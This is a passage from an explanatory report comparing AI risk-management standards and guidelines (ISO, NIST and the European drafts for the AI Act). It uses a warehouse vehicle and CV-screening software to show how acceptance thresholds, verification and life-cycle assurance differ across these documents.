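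Both firms have followed the guideline. They set criteria in advance, identified the risk, analysed it with the same figures, compared the result with their criteria and recorded the decision. They agree on the facts. One of the principles in ISO 31000 is that a structured approach contributes to "consistent and comparable results". Each firm may well be consistent from year to year, but nobody can compare the two firms' verdicts without looking up their criteria.

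Neither criterion is obviously right. Firm A could expand to 1,000 vehicles and expect 73 contacts a year, and every vehicle would still pass. Firm B's criterion depends on what counts as a fleet. A fleet of 13 vehicles would pass, with 0.95 expected contacts a year, but a fleet of 14 would fail. Firm B could therefore meet its criterion by dividing its vehicles among eight subsidiaries, without reducing the total risk. The workers might prefer a limit on each person's chance of being hit. If 200 people share the warehouse and are equally exposed, each can expect one contact about every 27 years. That average could understate the risk for some of them, since misses probably cluster in dark aisles and among people whose jobs make them crouch.

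The firms can also monitor the vehicles very differently, yet both could say that they monitor the risk. Each fleet has about two misses a day but only one contact every 50 days. If Firm A records only injuries, it may need many months to notice that the detector has become worse. If Firm B logs every miss that a second sensor or a worker reports, it could notice within weeks.

### The NIST framework

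NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) organises similar guidance into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Congress had passed a law in 2020 directing NIST to produce it. "Govern" applies to the whole organisation and includes its policies, responsibilities and culture. Teams can apply the other three functions to a particular system. For the warehouse vehicle, a team would map where it operates and whom it could harm, measure how often the detector misses people, and manage the risk by deciding what to fix first and whether to go ahead.

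NIST breaks each function down into more specific outcomes. One outcome under "measure" is that someone has shown the system to be safe, with a residual risk no higher than the risk tolerance. The organisation sets that tolerance, so the acceptance criterion can differ from one organisation to another. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It says organisations should follow the existing rules of their sector and, where there are none, define a "reasonable" tolerance, but Firm A and Firm B would each call their own criterion reasonable.

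NIST says that if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, an organisation should safely halt development and deployment until it can manage the risks sufficiently. This is the closest the framework comes to setting a limit, and a manager under pressure to launch a product might find it useful. But organisations must largely judge for themselves what "significant" and "sufficiently" mean. Firm A might decide that a bruised ankle every 50 days is not significant, even though the next contact could break someone's leg.

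The agency acknowledges that AI risks are hard to measure. It reports a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable methods, and warns that laboratory results may differ from results in real use. A developer and its customer may also use different metrics. AI systems are also hard to compare with people because they perform tasks differently. For example, a warehouse owner might want to know whether the vehicle is safer than a forklift driver, but a driver who tires late in a shift and a camera that misses crouching people endanger different workers at different times.

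As of 2026, NIST is revising its *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). According to a notice on the framework, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The deletions would change which harms the framework mentions, which could matter for CV screening, but they would not affect safety thresholds, because the framework has none.

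NIST has also published more specific material. A 2024 profile proposes actions for managing the risks of generative AI. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile that will guide operators towards specific practices "to consider". That wording suggests the profile will be more concrete than the framework but no more binding.

Another draft, on testing, was released in August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This could improve verification, the part of a checkable requirement that general AI guidance often covers least. But if every organisation designs its own test, two of them may test the same vehicle differently and get different results.

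Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that a presidential order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in non-statutory documents. The legal definition of AI has not changed. NIST's topic page on AI now has the title *Super intelligence* (2017), but it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management system

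Unlike both guidelines, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, contains requirements that an auditor can find an organisation has failed to meet. It is a standard for management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to pursue its goals. ISO 9001 is the equivalent for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. These standards share a structure that runs from context and leadership through planning, support and operation to evaluation and improvement. ISO's *Risk management* (2020) explains how the clauses of ISO 31000 relate to that structure, so an organisation can run the loop inside its management system.

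The main clauses use "shall" and require the organisation to have an AI policy, define risk criteria, assess and treat its AI risks, and assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must also keep records, carry out internal audits and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists controls, for example on data quality and information for users. The organisation must state which controls it needs and justify any it leaves out.

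An auditor could therefore fail Firm A for having no risk criteria or for ignoring the ones it has, but not merely because its criterion allows more contacts than Firm B's. Both firms could obtain certificates, which would cover their management systems and not their vehicles. ISO 14971 also leaves the criterion open, but its auditors at least start from a particular medical device.

### The missing element

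The four elements of a checkable requirement show how the documents differ:

| Document | Obligation | Defined property or measure | Acceptance criterion | Method of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | No, guidelines only | No, the organisation chooses | No, the organisation sets its own | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | No, guidance only | Partly: it lists objectives and sources of risk | No, the organisation sets its own | No |
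| NIST framework | No, use is voluntary | Partly: it names characteristics such as safety and fairness | No, the organisation sets its own tolerance | No, the organisation chooses its tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, on the organisation | Yes for the management system, no for product safety | Yes for the management system, no for product safety | Audit of the management system, no set product test |

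Replacing every "should" in ISO/IEC 23894 with "shall" would produce text close to the risk clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, but Firm A would still accept the vehicle and Firm B would still reject it.

For the warehouse vehicle, the acceptance criterion is therefore the most important missing element. A purchase contract can supply an obligation, and engineers know how to count contacts and test a vehicle with a dummy. But more engineering knowledge will not settle how much risk the people in the warehouse should bear, so somebody has to decide it.

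Requiring all firms to use the same measure would help even if the guidelines set no limit. If both firms had to report expected contacts per worker per year, and their workforces were the same size and had the same exposure, they would report the same number. A customer, insurer or trade union could then compare them with other firms and ask Firm A why it considers that number acceptable. At present Firm A can report one contact in 13.7 years while Firm B reports one every 50 days, and a reader might easily conclude that Firm A's vehicles are safer.

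CV screening lacks a criterion for fairness, and people also disagree about how to measure it. An auditor could compare men's and women's average scores, the shares of each that the software shortlists, or how often it rejects qualified applicants from each group. The software might do well on one measure and badly on another. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends involving stakeholders in defining fairness, which is a sensible way to start, but two companies could consult different people and choose different measures.

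### Why the drafters left the threshold out

The guidelines omit a threshold deliberately. NIST's stated aims for the framework included making it "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", and the agency wanted organisations of any size to be able to use it in any sector, for any application of AI. ISO and IEC likewise wrote ISO/IEC 23894 for everyone who develops, produces, deploys or uses AI.

A single threshold would not work across that range. Contacts per year is a meaningful measure for a warehouse vehicle but not for CV screening. Even among vehicles, contact with a loaded truck is more dangerous than contact with a slow 20-kilogram cart. A limit strict enough for the truck could make the cart needlessly expensive, while a limit suited to the cart could get someone killed if applied to the truck.

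Guidelines can also set thresholds too early. NIST expects risk tolerances to change as AI systems, policies and norms evolve, and it warns that measurements can be oversimplified or gamed. If a guideline set a pass mark for detecting people in one set of test images, developers could tune their models to those images without making the vehicles safer in a real warehouse. A company that has to assess its own risks may find hazards that such a test would miss.

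ISO says that organisations also cannot use the parent guideline, ISO 31000, for certification, although they can use it to guide audit programmes and as a benchmark for their own practices. ISO 31000 was written as a management guide, so it would be unfair to call it a failed safety standard. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023 and now lists it as due for revision.

This defence is strongest where another document supplies the limits, as ISO 3691-4 does for driverless trucks. The warehouse vehicle's supplier can use ISO/IEC 23894 to look for unfamiliar hazards and ISO 3691-4 for how reliable the control system must be. It still has to set its own limit for the camera model's misses.

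The defence is weaker for CV screening, where the developer has no comparable product standard. NIST concedes that a risk-management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts while difficulties in specifying risk tolerance remain unresolved. The guidelines may therefore help developers least when they have nothing else to rely on.

Letting organisations set their own criteria also creates a conflict of interest. In 2022 the ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, commented on the second draft of NIST's framework, asking NIST to address the competing incentives of profit-seeking organisations and of unequal societies whose members differ in their tolerance of risk. It also asked for more substantial guidance on whether to build or deploy an AI system at all. In the warehouse, Firm A saves money by accepting the vehicle, while its workers bear the risk of injury.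 ISO/IEC 23894 recommends a dialogue with such people. The workers might well argue for Firm B's criterion, but Firm A could hear and record their objections and still keep its own.

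## How European drafters are turning guidance into requirements

European drafters are writing AI standards that contain requirements and are meant to protect people, not the company that applies them. Their draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. The standard on quality management, EN 18286, is finished, and following it counts as evidence that a company meets one article of the AI Act.

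### Why the AI Act needed its own standards

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The AI Act takes this approach to high-risk systems, which include software used in hiring. Its essential requirements, in Articles 9 to 15, cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires providers to have a quality management system.

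CEN and CENELEC could have saved time by adopting ISO and IEC texts, but those texts cover risks to an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose the CV-screening software disadvantages women, and its maker expects the resulting legal claims to cost €50,000 a year and correcting the software to cost €200,000 a year. A manager who looks only at the firm's finances might buy insurance and leave the software alone, which would protect the firm but not the women the software rejects.

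The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable as the standard for Article 17 after finding "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may still find much of its paperwork useful, but the certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity with the Act.

The new draft follows the Act's approach. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the public sample of prEN 18228, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and its scope excludes risks to organisations themselves. Damage to property or the environment counts if it can affect people's health, safety or rights. The drafters may have narrowed the scope over time. A Slovenian summary in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, which probably describes an earlier version, also mentions effects on organisations and the market.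 The summary says the document will provide methods for judging whether a set of measures would achieve an acceptable level of risk, which the current scope does not mention.

Much of the draft's structure comes from ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. The draft takes its definition of a risk-management file from that standard and puts its clauses in a similar order. The main gap in ISO 14971 is that it sets no limit on risk, and the draft doesn't set one either.

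### The draft on risk management, clause by clause

CEN and CENELEC sell the full draft. The free sample ends partway through the definitions, so it does not include the text of clauses 4 to 12. The scope, definitions and headings still show a good deal about how the standard would work.

Clause 4 covers the risk management system, including management's responsibilities, staff competence, a plan and a file of records. It spends about four pages on risk acceptability criteria. Top management needs a policy for establishing these criteria, and the draft has separate processes for residual risk and overall residual risk. An annex discusses the objective evidence behind the criteria, which CEN-CENELEC define as data that support the existence or truth of something. Such data can come from observation, measurement or tests. A supplier who judged a risk to be low would presumably need to show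 why.

Clause 5 fits this process to the life cycle of the AI system, and clause 6 covers risk analysis. The provider starts from the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, whether deliberate or accidental. For example, warehouse workers might ride on the vehicle or hang a jacket over its camera. The definition of misuse also includes interaction with other AI systems. For the CV-screening software, these could include chatbots that applicants use to fill their CVs with phrases the software scores highly.

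The provider then traces how a hazard could lead to harm. The draft distinguishes the hazard, the risk scenario, the hazardous situation and the harm. For the warehouse vehicle, the hazard might be a heavy machine in motion. In one scenario, a worker crouches in a dim aisle and the model fails to detect them. The hazardous situation is a person in the path of a vehicle that is not slowing down, and the harm is a broken leg. Separating these steps helps engineers find different points at which to intervene, such as by lighting the aisle, retraining the model or lowering the vehicle's speed.

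After estimating each risk, the provider evaluates it under clause 7. The draft's introduction tells the provider to take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, which means accepted good practice and does not necessarily include experimental research. If most makers of warehouse vehicles combined a camera with a laser scanner, a supplier using only a camera would need to explain why. For CV screening, practice may be too unsettled to provide a similar benchmark.

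Clause 8 covers testing, including test plans, tests in real-world conditions, monitoring and reports. The Act requires providers to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds before they test, so a provider cannot run 1,000 trials, count 12 misses and then set the limit at 12. An assessor could check this by comparing the date and contents of the test plan with the report. But the provider still chooses the threshold, and the same vehicle would also pass under a plan that allowed 20 misses.

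Clause 9 sets out a hierarchy of risk control. The Act gives much the same order as ISO 12100, with design first, then protective measures, then information and training. It requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible". That phrase leaves room for argument, because a supplier could almost always reduce risk further by making the vehicle slower. If assessors read it literally, they might fail every useful vehicle, but if they let suppliers weigh every improvement against its cost, the obligation could become much weaker than it sounds.

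The provider must also verify that the controls work and decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. Clause 10 adds an evaluation of overall residual risk, since risks that are individually acceptable can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose a supplier accepts one injury per vehicle in ten years from collisions, one from falling loads and one from people being trapped against racks. If all three risks are at the limit, each vehicle injures someone every 3.3 years on average.

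Clause 11 requires a review of the risk management, and clause 12 requires the provider to continue the process after sale by collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it. The draft's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights as well as deaths and serious injuries. This makes monitoring harder for the CV-screening company than for the vehicle's supplier, because a worker knows when a vehicle has hit them, while an unfairly rejected applicant usually sees only a rejection email and may not know the decision was unfair.

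Unlike ISO/IEC 23894, the draft imposes an obligation, which is the first element of a checkable requirement. It also strengthens two other elements. The provider must define what it measures and plan how to test it. The provider must also have an objective acceptance criterion, but still chooses its level. The method of verification remains fairly open too, because the draft defines verification to include inspections, tests, alternative calculations and document reviews.

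Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the draft applies to the product itself. A note in the definitions indicates that checking conformity includes checking whether the AI system's overall residual risk is acceptable. An assessor could therefore fail a vehicle that does not meet its supplier's own limit, even if the supplier's records were perfect.

### Whether the two firms would still disagree

Firm A accepted its warehouse vehicles because it allowed one contact per vehicle in ten years. Firm B rejected identical vehicles because it allowed only one contact a year across its fleet of 100. This disagreement might disappear under prEN 18228 because the draft is meant for providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market or into service under their own name. If both firms bought their vehicles from one supplier, that supplier would set the criterion for both, though Firm B could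 still refuse to buy.

Two suppliers could still diverge, as could the two firms if each built its own vehicles. Both original criteria are numerical and could probably pass as objective, but the requirement for evidence would make some numbers harder to defend. Suppose records from comparable warehouses show that a forklift with a human driver touches someone once in 20 years. Firm A's criterion allows twice as many contacts, and its vehicles, at one contact in 13.7 years, are also worse than the forklifts. An assessor could reasonably ask why Firm A considers this acceptable.

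But the forklift data can support different criteria. One supplier might choose one contact in 20 years because that matches human drivers. Another might choose one in 100 years, equivalent to Firm B's criterion for 100 vehicles, because the best competing vehicles achieve it. A vehicle with one contact in 50 years would pass the first criterion and fail the second.

The order of controls may do more to make the firms' designs converge. Suppose a second sensor would detect nine in ten of the people the camera misses. Contacts in each fleet would fall from 7.3 a year to 0.73, which satisfies both criteria. If the Act requires Firm A to add the sensor because it is technically feasible, the firms end up with the same vehicle without agreeing on a threshold. This works only if assessors are willing to reject a vehicle that the supplier could have made safer, even if it already meets the supplier's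 criterion.

Providers of CV-screening software can diverge more because they can choose the measure as well as the limit. Suppose that the software shortlists 10 per cent of male applicants and 7 per cent of female applicants. One company limits the difference to 5 percentage points, so the software passes with a difference of 3. Another requires the women's rate to be at least 80 per cent of the men's, so the same software fails at 70 per cent. Both criteria are objective in the sense that anyone with the data can apply them, but two careful and honest companies can still reach opposite verdicts by choosing different ones.

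Under the draft, other standards or regulations can also require specific methods for a particular system. ISO 3691-4 could therefore still apply to the vehicle's control system, and prEN 18228 could cover hazards outside it.

### What EN 18286 gives a provider

EN 18286 specifies how a provider should organise itself to comply with the Act. Article 17 requires written policies and procedures covering matters such as design, testing, data management, incident reporting and staff responsibilities. An auditor can check whether a company has a procedure for reporting serious incidents, who runs it and whether staff followed it for the most recent one.

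The post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* (adamleonsmith) uses "quality" to mean compliance with the whole Act, which it describes as product-safety regulation. A general quality system might treat the CV-screening software as a success if employers liked it and it rarely crashed. Under EN 18286, the company's procedures would also have to address applicants the employers never meet.

The standard's public enquiry, when outsiders can comment and national standards bodies vote, began on 30 October 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed on both voting criteria, the number of countries in favour and their weighted share of the population. It also attracted 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC nevertheless published the finished standard in July 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera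 norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on 19 October the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal.

EN 18286 probably changes less for most providers than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it declares that the standard "changes everything". The standard supports Article 17, so the presumption of conformity covers only that article. It does not cover whether the provider's risk management meets Article 9, its data meet Article 10, or humans can oversee the system as Article 14 requires. Authorities can also rebut the presumption if they find evidence that the provider does not comply.

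The CV-screening company could therefore have an excellent quality system and still sell software that ranks women unfairly. EN 18286 would help an investigator find out who approved the software and which tests they saw, but it would not specify how large a disparity should have stopped the release.

The citation of EN 18286 also shows that a harmonised standard can regulate a company's processes where the law itself does. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards says that requirements should concern the design and properties of products, not a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 is mostly about the company, but so is Article 17. The same reasoning could support the clause on staff competence in prEN 18228, because Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management system. It is a weaker argument for leaving the acceptable level of risk unspecified.

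### Missed deadlines and a later start

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the delays. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 it revised the request and extended the deadline to August. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines.

One cause may have been the quality of the drafts. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them against the European Commission's checklist. The Commission reports that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. Seven Commission officials also observe the committee's work and can advise on the law, but they do not vote or draft.

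Legislators then passed Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to European Parliament Research, the regulation gives the late standards as one reason for the delay.

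As of October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only one of the requested standards to have been published. Drafts on other subjects, including datasets and human oversight, remained in progress. prEN 18228 depends on one of these drafts, prEN 18229-1, for some of its requirements.

| Standard | Subject | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Publication in July 2026, citation in October 2026 |
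| prEN 18228 | Risk management | European enquiry from 7 May 2026, German public enquiry until 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | European enquiry from 28 May 2026 |

The dates for the German enquiry come from *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft's page on the website of DIN, the German standards body, and those for prEN 18229-1 come from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026). iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18228. If the Commission then took about three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, the CV-screening company would have about five months before the Act's high-risk rules applied to it. That is a short time to rebuild a testing programme, and another failed vote could make it shorter. The company could start from the draft, but the requirements might later change.

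### Who should set the thresholds

prEN 18228 reflects the drafters' doubts, which Pouget and Zuhdi reported in 2024, about their authority to set thresholds for fundamental rights. It discusses these rights in an informative annex. The contents list in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the annex covers who must respect a right, the scope, strength and character of the right, and how to assess the extent of an interference.

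The law bans torture without exception but lets authorities limit privacy for a good enough reason. Discrimination law can also permit a rule that disadvantages women if it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. A requirement to lift heavy loads, for example, might be justified for warehouse staff but not for accountants. The same 20 per cent disparity between men and women could therefore be lawful in one job and unlawful in another, so a standards committee has good reason to hesitate before setting a numerical limit in a general document.

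The Commission's checklist makes the drafters' job harder by requiring them to avoid interpreting legal requirements while writing clearly enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. They can do both for a vehicle's stopping distance. For an acceptable disparity in hiring, setting almost any number would mean interpreting the law, but leaving it out lets each provider choose its own. prEN 18228 leaves the number out. When the Commission assesses the final text, it will have to decide whether "objective criteria" limit the provider's choice enough.

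If a standard leaves the number out, the provider makes the decision instead of a committee. The decision is just as political, and the provider has a financial interest in the outcome. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns on corporate lobbying, is concerned with democratic control. According to the European Commission's summary of its complaint, the group argues that harmonised standards are part of EU law, affect fundamental rights and should therefore meet the rule-of-law principles of openness and accountability. It agrees with the drafters at least that such choices are not purely technical. The drafters respond by avoiding thresholds, while the group wants to know who takes part in the drafting and whom they represent.

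Providers have mixed interests in a fixed limit. The Commission says that companies seek the presumption of conformity because it gives them legal certainty. A fixed limit would give them more certainty, because the CV-screening company could test its software and know whether it met the limit. If the company sets its own limit, it may have to defend that limit years later to an authority or a court. But a company with poor results may prefer to choose its own limit, and a careful competitor then has to compete with it on price.

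Article 41 of the AI Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, for example if the standards arrive late or do not adequately address fundamental rights. These specifications give the same presumption of conformity as the standards. As with diagnostic tests, the Commission has more authority than a private committee to decide what is acceptable.

The European Commission has been reluctant to use its power to adopt common specifications for AI. In February 2026 it said that it was not planning any at that stage, although it might issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The Commission values the technical knowledge and consensus that industry and other groups bring to standards. If it did adopt common specifications, officials would still have to do the hardest work, which is to choose a measure of fairness, gather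 evidence on what current software can achieve, and explain why one limit suits accountants, nurses and warehouse staff. A narrow specification for one use, such as a common way of reporting shortlisting rates by sex, seems more realistic than a threshold for all hiring software.

The dispute over who decides led to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of one working group and for the affiliations of the experts on the committee. The Commission replied that it did not hold these documents. CEN and CENELEC's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, and their code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another's identity or affiliation.

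This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether large companies dominate the committee, as the group claims. The Commission points to a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. But the results are behind a login, and an "independent" expert could be a consultant with corporate clients. The Commission also resists applying its own conflict-of-interest rules, because they would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. That is a reasonable argument for including those companies, but it does much less to justify withholding their names.

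In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on public access to finished harmonised standards but not on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants. In the decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration, concluding that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. If CEN and CENELEC keep their present rules, the public will be able to read that prEN 18228 sets no acceptable risk levels but won't be able to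 find out who argued for leaving them out.

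## Life-cycle standards and machine learning in safety functions

ISO/IEC 5338, the international standard on the life cycle of AI systems, sets out the work involved from the first idea to disposal. An auditor can check whether a company has done this work, but the standard does not specify how well the finished system must perform. Standards such as IEC 61508 apply the life cycle more strictly, requiring engineers to verify each stage against the specification from the stage before. Machine learning disrupts this stage-by-stage verification, and testing can only partly make up for it. Showing by testing alone that the warehouse vehicle's detector is reliable enough would take a fleet of 100 vehicles about four years.

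### What ISO/IEC 5338 adds

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023) extends two older standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 for systems of any kind and ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 for software. The older standards divide life-cycle work into processes, such as purchasing, project planning, design, verification and maintenance, and give each a purpose, outcomes, activities and tasks.

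ISO/IEC 5338 keeps some existing processes unchanged, such as infrastructure management, and adds advice on AI to others. The new processes are knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and continuous validation. Knowledge acquisition matters most for systems that engineers build from human expertise, such as rules a doctor has explained to them. In AI data engineering, a team gathers, labels and prepares the data for training and testing a model.

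Continuous validation means testing the model again after deployment. It can reveal data drift, when the inputs change, and concept drift, when the desired output changes. For the CV-screening software, data drift might occur if applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots, and concept drift if an employer stops requiring a degree. ISO/IEC point out that continuous validation is also useful for models that have stopped learning, because the world can still change.

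An organisation that claims conformity must implement all the processes, activities and tasks, or justify and document leaving any out as irrelevant. This makes ISO/IEC 5338 more demanding than ISO/IEC 23894, which contains only guidance. But much of what it requires comes from the older standards. In the purchasing process, the general activities "shall apply", while the advice on buying training data uses "should". A supplier could therefore buy photographs of warehouse workers without asking whether the seller can provide more next year, and still conform. For project planning, quality management and several other processes, the standard adds only points to consider, with no new activities or tasks.

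The public sample of the standard ends before the clauses on data engineering and continuous validation, so their wording is not freely available. According to the contents list, data engineering takes up about three pages and continuous validation about one.

The standard also "does not prescribe a specific life cycle". Teams may repeat stages or return to earlier ones. According to a note, stages can have entry and exit criteria based on the system's requirements, so one team might release a detector that finds 99 per cent of people while another waits until its detector finds 99.99 per cent. This suits developers who cannot know in advance how well a model will work. For safety-critical systems, ISO/IEC refer readers to ISO/IEC TR 5469.

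### How a safety life cycle fits together

Safety engineers often draw software development as a V. On the way down, they write increasingly detailed specifications, and on the way up, they test the product against each one. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) notes that both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 use this model.

For example, a warehouse vehicle might detect obstacles with a laser scanner and ordinary software. The hazard analysis might lead to a requirement that the vehicle stop for any obstacle within three metres. The software specification turns this into a rule that the software must cut the motor's power within a tenth of a second if two successive scans measure less than three metres. A programmer writes the code, and a reviewer compares it with the rule. A tester then tries distances of 2.99 and 3.01 metres. Finally, engineers combine the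 software with the scanner and brakes and drive the vehicle at an obstacle.

If the vehicle fails the final test, the engineers can work back through the documents until they find the faulty step. They may also decide that three metres was the wrong distance, but then they have to identify the later steps this affects and repeat them.

ISO/IEC 5338 also includes verification and validation, but it describes a process with less stable requirements, in which teams write some, demonstrate a prototype and then refine what they wrote. This may be the only practical way to find out what employers want from the CV-screening software. In a safety function, however, it creates the risk that a team will adjust the requirement to fit what the model can do.

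### Where machine learning breaks the chain

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) lists five problems with verifying and validating AI. The most basic is that there may be no specification to start from. "Detect every person" is a clear goal, but nobody can write down what every person looks like to a camera. Developers instead collect example images, and training produces a rule from them. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) calls some advanced functions suited to machine learning, such as those requiring perception, "unspecifiable in principle".

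The training images then serve as much of the specification, and they may have gaps. If they show nobody crouching, the model may treat a crouching worker as a box. A reviewer could read every line of the software without finding the omission, because it is in the data.

One part of the model's behaviour is also hard to separate from the rest. A neural network uses many of the same numerical parameters for all its decisions, so training it on more crouching people could make it worse at detecting people who carry boxes. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) adds that people cannot interpret these parameters, which limits how far engineers can trace a requirement to the part of the model that fulfils it.

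Test coverage also loses much of its meaning. For aircraft software at level C, tests must execute every statement in the program. But every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. Testers could try to cover situations instead of code, but ten kinds each of lighting, clothing, posture, load, background and camera angle would give them a million combinations to test, and they might still have overlooked another factor that matters.

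ISO/IEC's list also includes AI's "non-predictable nature". Bezzecchi and colleagues would object to the phrase, because a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs and its outputs reflect the statistics of its training data. The disagreement is partly about words, since a fixed model can give the same answer every time it is given the same image, yet its developers may be unable to tell what it will do with a new image without testing it. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that because IEC 61508 requires a predictable system, an AI system must be predictable in a statistical sense. Engineers would then treat its errors like random hardware failures and give them a share of the permitted failure rate.

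The last problem is drift. ISO/IEC warn that if a model keeps improving through use, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested, which undermines the evidence for its safety. A company can prevent this by freezing the model, but it cannot stop the warehouse from changing.

### How TR 5469 sorts AI systems

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. It was written for engineers who had little other guidance. According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbade it. IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly as a way to correct faults in a running system.

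The report proposes a classification based on how engineers use the AI and on how well existing methods can handle the technology. The usage levels run from A1 to D:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works within a safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A camera model that decides when the vehicle must stop |
| A2 | Works within a safety-related system but cannot make its decisions automatically | A model that diagnoses worn brakes |
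| B1 | Helps to develop the system, which can then make automated decisions using the resulting function | A tool that generates rules for the braking software |
| B2 | Helps to develop the system, without automated decision-making by the resulting function | A tool that helps engineers develop a brake-wear display |
| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that changes how often vehicles meet people |
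| D | Has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it | A stock-counting model on an isolated computer |

*ISO IEC DTR 5469*, the final draft of the report, divides technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review using existing functional safety standards, which might include a small decision tree with readable branches. Class II covers technology for which those standards are insufficient but engineers can identify other suitable methods. Class III covers technology for which they cannot identify such methods.

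The camera model is clearly at usage level A1, but its class is harder to determine. One assessor might accept extensive testing and monitoring as suitable methods and choose Class II, while another might consider them inadequate and choose Class III. The classification helps them identify their disagreement but does not settle who is right.

When developers cannot directly show compliance with existing standards, the report offers a "three-stage realization principle". iTeh Standards, which sells the report, describes the stages as model creation, validation and execution. At each stage, developers select the properties that matter for their application and look for methods to achieve them. The report also covers how to derive acceptance criteria for the stages.

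For the warehouse vehicle, a team might require a minimum number of training images of crouching people, a maximum miss rate in validation, and a monitor that slows the vehicle when the picture becomes too dark. All of these could become checkable requirements if they had numbers and test procedures. But teams choose the properties case by case, so another supplier could leave out the monitor or set a higher miss rate.

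An annex of about three pages maps the life cycle in ISO/IEC 5338 to the software life cycle in IEC 61508. A supplier that follows both standards could use the mapping to see, for example, which safety activities should accompany data preparation. But the evidence from two matched stages may differ. Verification under IEC 61508 needs a specification to compare the software with, while the developers of a model that interprets camera images may have only labelled images.

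TR 5469 applies to the warehouse vehicle but is much less useful to the makers of CV-screening software. Its definition of harm covers injury and damage to health, property or the environment, but not discrimination. ISO/IEC 5338 covers both systems because it is not specifically about safety.

### How long it takes to test a detector

Each of Firm A's vehicles encounters people 200 times a day, or ten times an hour over a 20-hour day. At that rate, a detector that misses one person in 10,000 produces 0.001 misses per hour. SIL 2, which matches the level that ISO 3691-4 set for detecting people, allows fewer than 0.000001 dangerous failures per hour, a thousandth of that figure. To meet the limit, the detector could miss no more than one person in ten million.

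Even if only one miss in 100 leads to contact, the rate would be 0.00001 contacts per hour, still ten times the limit. This comparison is also too generous. Engineers usually consider people's chances of avoiding harm when they choose the safety level, so they should not count those chances again when they measure the detector.

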